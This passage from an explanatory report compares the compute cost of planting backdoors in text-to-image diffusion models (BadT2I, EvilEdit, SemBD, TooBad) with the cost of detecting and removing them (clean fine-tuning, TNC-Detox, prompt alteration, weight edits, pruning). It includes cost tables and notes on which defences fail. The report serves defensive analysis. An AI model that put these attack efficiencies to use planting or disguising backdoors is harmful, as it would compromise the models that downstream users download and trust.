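| BadT2I | 43,962 seconds | 500 captioned images | 47.5% |
| Personalisation | 144 seconds | 6 images | 69.8% |
| Rickrolling | 64 seconds | 635,561 captions, no images | 98.4% |
| EvilEdit | 1 second | None | 100% |

EvilEdit took the least compute of the attacks compared and was also the most reliable. Its designers ran the comparison and had a reason to prefer that result, but their figures for BadT2I are fairly close to the 65.8 and 73 per cent that BadT2I's own designers reported for object swaps. The paper wrongly describes its hardware as a consumer-grade card. The tests used an A800, a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory. EvilEdit changes so few weights, though, that a much smaller card could probably do the same job.

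EvilEdit takes longer when the attacker's target is a specific image rather than something a phrase can describe. Preparing such a target took another 301 seconds, bringing the total to about 0.08 GPU-hours. With five backdoors in one model, the ASR was still 99.5 per cent.

Personalisation attacks can damage a model's ordinary output badly enough that a user would notice without knowing anything about triggers. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* used four to six pictures and a single V100, an older card. Its DreamBooth version ran for 300 steps with a batch size of 2, or 600 training samples. On average, the attacked models drew a recognisable backpack, bowl, can, clock, dog, car or fridge in only 6 to 43 per cent of attempts, depending on the object, while the clean model managed 94 per cent or more.

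The other version used Textual Inversion, which trains a new entry in the text encoder's vocabulary without changing the denoiser. Training ran for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 4, or 8,000 images counting repeats, and left ordinary pictures almost unchanged. A defender could find the added entry without any GPU time by comparing the vocabulary file with Stable Diffusion's public original, although the paper argues that the entry would be hard to find among tens of thousands.

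SemBD needed 800 steps and no images, according to *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Each step should take a tiny fraction of the compute of a BadT2I step, because the denoiser never processes an image.

Later work has also reduced the computation needed for the older kind of attack, which trains on pictures. *BadBlocks* (2025) trains selected blocks of the denoiser and freezes the rest, so the attack can run on consumer graphics cards. In *STEDiff*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report planting backdoors up to 15.07 times as fast with 82 per cent less GPU memory. If that maximum applied to the 12.2-hour object swap, the run would take about 49 minutes. Part of the saving comes from the finding that only some denoising steps matter much for planting a backdoor. TNC-Detox uses a similar regularity to save computation for the defender.

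Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, worked mainly with generators that take no prompt and with triggers hidden in the starting noise. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, preparation took about 5 minutes and a full run of 50 epochs took about 2 hours on an RTX A6000 Ada. The backdoor was nearly complete after 3 to 5 epochs, or 12 to 17 minutes including preparation. Earlier methods needed 30 to 50 epochs, or 72 to 120 minutes at the same pace, so TooBad was roughly 4 to 10 times faster.

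TooBad also makes removal harder for the defender. Elijah, which removes a backdoor after reconstructing its trigger from the weights, detected none of the TooBad models, and two newer defences of the same kind did no better. A defender who relied on them would have no reconstructed trigger to train against.

### What 10,000 clean steps cost

The BadT2I persistence test gives the best-documented compute estimate for clean fine-tuning, because the same team ran the attack and the clean training. At the attack's pace of at most 8 GPU-hours per 2,000 steps, the 10,000 clean steps would have taken at most 40 GPU-hours. They left the backdoor patch largely in place.

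The true cost was probably well below 40 GPU-hours, since a clean step involves less work than an attack step. Clean fine-tuning minimises one error, the ordinary noise-prediction loss. The patch attack minimises two:

$$L = \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{p,t},t,c_{\text{tr}})-\epsilon\rVert_2^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_{p,t}$ is the noisy latent of a picture with the patch pasted in, $c_{\text{tr}}$ is its triggered caption, and $\hat\epsilon$ is a frozen clean copy of the denoiser. The first term trains the model to produce the patch, and the second keeps the model close to the clean copy on ordinary captions. Computing the second term requires running the clean copy as well.

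A rough estimate of the effect uses one forward pass of the denoiser on one image as the unit of work. Updating the weights also requires a backward pass, which takes about two units by a common rule of thumb, so a clean training image takes 3 units. If the attack uses every image in both terms, each image takes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 units, and the bound for 10,000 clean steps falls from 40 to about 17 GPU-hours. If the program instead divides each batch between the two terms, the average is 3.5 units per image and the bound is about 34 GPU-hours.

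The timing by Wang, Guo and colleagues gives another estimate. In an object swap, each image passes once through the trained model and once through the frozen copy, which takes 4 units. A clean step would take three quarters of 5.5 seconds, so 10,000 clean steps would take about 11 GPU-hours. This assumes that the clean run also had a batch size of 16 and that the timed attack ran for 8,000 steps.

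In the persistence test, the clean run had two and a half times as many steps as the attack but, by the same count, took only 1.1 to 2.1 times as much work. It did not remove the patch, and how much work removal would take is unknown.

Other hidden behaviours took less compute to erase. The WatermarkDM picture disappeared within 2,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on each of four sets of images. Even if each step took as much compute as a BadT2I attack step, the total would be at most 8 GPU-hours, provided the batches were no larger.

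Converting these figures to another machine also depends on batch size. If the studio's planned run follows the standard Diffusers example, it will draw 60,000 training images. That is 38 per cent of the clean BadT2I run, or at most 15 GPU-hours, if 16 was the total batch size across all cards. If each card had a batch of 16, the share is 9 per cent, or at most 4 GPU-hours.

### What a targeted repair costs

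Wang, Gu and colleagues report that TNC-Detox takes about 3 minutes (0.05 GPU-hours) on one A100 for its 50 steps at a batch size of 2. They do not specify whether this includes making the training pictures, which could be the larger part of the work.

The method needs two pictures for each of its 100 prompt variants. Each picture takes 50 denoising steps, and with guidance the sampler runs the denoiser twice per step, so generating all 200 pictures takes about 20,000 forward passes. Training takes the equivalent of roughly 600. If the reported 3 minutes covered only training, generating the pictures at that pace would take another 100 minutes, bringing the whole repair to about 1.7 GPU-hours. This is probably an overestimate, because sampling is unlikely to be that slow on an A100.

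A defender could cut the sampling further by using only 10 variants, which were enough to remove the backdoor in the test. That takes 20 pictures, a tenth as many.

Detection comes before removal and requires its own compute. The auditor needs a baseline of normal behaviour, built from 500 clean prompts that the service provider supplies. Generating an image for each prompt takes about 50,000 forward passes in total, or a little over 4 GPU-hours at the same pessimistic speed. Each baseline works for only one guidance scale. Detection became much worse when the researchers compared images made at one scale with a baseline from another, so a service that lets users change the scale needs several baselines.

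After that, checking each prompt takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces the noise predictions while generating the image. Other detectors need more. UFID generates four images for every prompt and judges whether the prompt is suspicious by how much they vary. A service that ran it on every prompt would need about four times as much computation for image generation for as long as the service operated.

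Detection errors also add to the cost. TNC-Detect classified 93.8 per cent of prompts correctly for the BadT2I backdoor with an invisible trigger, but only 74.4 per cent for EvilEdit and 74.9 per cent for the personalisation attack. Someone would have to check the flagged pictures before any repair began, and at these prices an hour of that person's time probably costs more than the GPU.

### The ledger

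The table gives figures for Stable Diffusion, marked "r" if reported and "d" if derived. The number of images drawn is calculated assuming a total batch size of 16. The last column is GPU-hours multiplied by the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| | Training steps | Distinct images | Images drawn | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | | | | | |
| BadT2I, patch | 2,000 (r) | Not stated | 32,000 (d) | At most 8 (d) | At most $16 |
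| BadT2I, object swap | 8,000 (r) | 500 (r) | 128,000 (d) | 12.2 (d) | $24 |
| Personalisation, DreamBooth | 300 (r) | 4–6 (r) | 600 (d) | 0.04 (d) | $0.08 |
| EvilEdit | 0 (r) | 0 (r) | 0 (d) | 0.0003 (d) | Under $0.01 |
| SemBD | 800 (r) | 0 (d) | 0 (d) | – | – |
| **Removal** | | | | | |
| Clean fine-tuning, BadT2I patch (not removed) | 10,000 (r) | Not stated | 160,000 (d) | At most 40 (d) | At most $80 |
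| TNC-Detox, without detection | 50 (r) | 200, generated (d) | 200 (d) | 0.05 to 1.7 (d) | $0.10 to $3.40 |
| **Ceiling** | | | | | |
| Training a new model | – | – | – | 2,400 to 24,000 or more (d) | $4,800 to $48,000 or more |

The ceiling is the least reliable entry because it is converted from a passing remark in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that training from scratch may take hundreds if not thousands of GPU-days. The remark gives a rough order of magnitude, and a newer training recipe could fall well outside it. The ceiling shows only that even the failed clean run, at its upper bound, used less than 2 per cent of the lowest estimate of GPU time for training a new model.

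The compute needed to plant a backdoor is a poor guide to the compute needed to remove it. TNC-Detox used 50 steps against both BadT2I and EvilEdit. Going by the reported 3 minutes, the repair took about 1/240 as much compute time as the BadT2I object-swap attack and 180 times as much as the EvilEdit attack. These ratios differ because the attacks took very different amounts of time, while the repair time hardly changed. Both repairs cost very little money.

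Confirming that the backdoor is gone can take more compute than removing it. Testing 1,000 triggered pictures takes about 100,000 forward passes, roughly a fifth of the compute for 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning. The stricter test, with 2,000 pictures for each of 20 wordings, takes about 4 million passes, or eight times the compute of the fine-tuning.

### Options that need no training

Some defences leave the weights alone or change them in one pass, so they use very little computation. They can still damage the pictures.

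Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, alter each prompt slightly before the text encoder receives it. Their program replaces look-alike foreign letters with Latin ones and swaps some words for synonyms or translations, so "white cat" might become "white gato". It then makes small spelling changes, such as "beautful" for "beautiful". The altered prompt should mean nearly the same to the model but no longer contain the exact trigger. The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against three attacks, with two triggers for each.

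| Attack | Trigger | ASR, original → altered prompts | FID, original → altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two look-alike letters | 100% → 0% | 41.36 → 31.25 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% → 28% | 28.92 → 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% → 30% | 38.67 → 26.12 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% → 0% | 37.97 → 31.13 |
| Textual Inversion | A made-up token | 100% → 0% | 41.85 → 31.07 |

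The defence completely disabled four of the six triggers and added a little text processing per prompt. FID fell in every row, so by that measure the defence also improved the pictures.

That improvement deserves some suspicion because FID does not check whether each picture matches its prompt. If altered wording makes the pictures more varied, FID can fall even as individual pictures match the user's request less closely. Chew and colleagues take the lower scores to mean that the damage to the prompts' meaning is acceptable, but measuring how well pictures match the original prompts would have tested this directly. The FID prompts also all described faces. A misspelled or half-translated prompt could be a problem for the studio, which may care about an exact product name or a particular shade of green.

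In the VillanDiffusion results, more than a quarter of the altered prompts still produced the target, perhaps because some left the trigger intact or close enough to work.

A trigger based on meaning would be even harder to disable by rewording prompts. SemBD responds to new wordings of its trigger sentence, so replacing words with synonyms should do little. The attack does depend on the whole scene being present. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoor activated on 7 per cent of prompts without the subject, 14.5 per cent without the action, 3 per cent without the object and 17.8 per cent without the setting. On the larger SDXL, it still activated on 37.8 per cent of prompts without the subject. A rewrite that reliably disabled this backdoor would have to remove part of what the user asked for.

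Altering prompts also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it protects nobody who runs a copy of the model without the filter.

An owner who knows the trigger can instead edit the weights directly, using the same family of methods as EvilEdit. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested two such edits, including REFACT, which changes the text encoder. Against BadT2I's invisible-character trigger, REFACT cut the ASR from 100 to 0.5 per cent and barely changed FID on ordinary prompts (39.27 to 39.39). When the trigger was a sentence, the ASR was still 74.5 per cent after the edit.

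UCE, which changes cross-attention, had the opposite pattern. It cut the sentence trigger's ASR to 0.1 per cent and raised FID from 41.19 to 46.67, about the same increase as with TNC-Detox. It also disabled the invisible-character trigger, but FID rose from 39.27 to 128.50, effectively ruining the model. An owner who knew the trigger could try both edits and keep the better model, probably using less GPU time than a single repair by training. REFACT did little better than UCE against the personalisation backdoor, which kept an ASR of 81.7 per cent.

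Pruning takes almost no compute and doesn't require knowing the trigger, but in a test on a SemBD model it removed the backdoor only when it also badly degraded the model. Deleting up to 30 per cent of the weights left the ASR at 97 per cent or higher. Deleting 40 per cent lowered it to 63 per cent, and deleting 50 per cent lowered it to zero. At 50 per cent, FID had doubled, from 23.83 to 47.53, and the score for how well ordinary pictures matched their prompts had dropped from 25.32 to 17.36.

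### Who pays

The attacker inserts the backdoor once, but each person who downloads the model has to try to remove it separately. Suppose that 1,000 people each fine-tune the model for 10,000 steps on clean data to try to remove the same patch backdoor. On the estimates above, they would use between 11,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours in total, about as much as training a new model might take. The attacker would have used at most 8 GPU-hours to insert a basic patch backdoor, and it would probably still be there.

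If a user was going to fine-tune anyway, any weakening of the backdoor during that run takes almost no extra training. The studio does extra training only if it continues past the point where its own pictures stop improving, and from then on it also risks overfitting to its catalogue.

If the suspicious model is just a copy of a well-known one, the studio is better off fine-tuning the original, downloaded from the official account. Wang, Guo and colleagues describe attackers who publish a model under an account name almost identical to the official one. Fine-tuning the original takes the same GPU time as fine-tuning the suspicious copy, and it does not depend on any backdoor fading. This option is not available when the suspicious model has abilities that the original lacks, such as a style that an unknown uploader spent weeks on. The studio then has to choose between paying for a repair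 and paying to recreate the style.

A hub that hosts models could repair a model once, so that every later download would be clean. With TNC-Detox, this would cost between ten cents and a few dollars per backdoor. But TNC-Detox starts from a suspicious prompt. A company that runs the model as a service can find one among its users' prompts, while a hub that only stores files has no access to what people type on their own computers.

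Wang, Gu and colleagues assign detection, and so its cost, to an auditor such as a government agency or a platform, while the service provider handles the repair. Providers may hesitate to share their noise predictions because others could use them to copy the model, so the researchers suggest that the auditor process the predictions inside a sealed computing environment. They leave the cost of that arrangement to future work.

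Successfully repairing a model on the hub would not fix copies that people had already downloaded, merged with other models or uploaded again under new names. Popular image models have many such copies, and each may need its own repair and quality check. The attacker can plant a new backdoor with EvilEdit in about a second and upload the model again.
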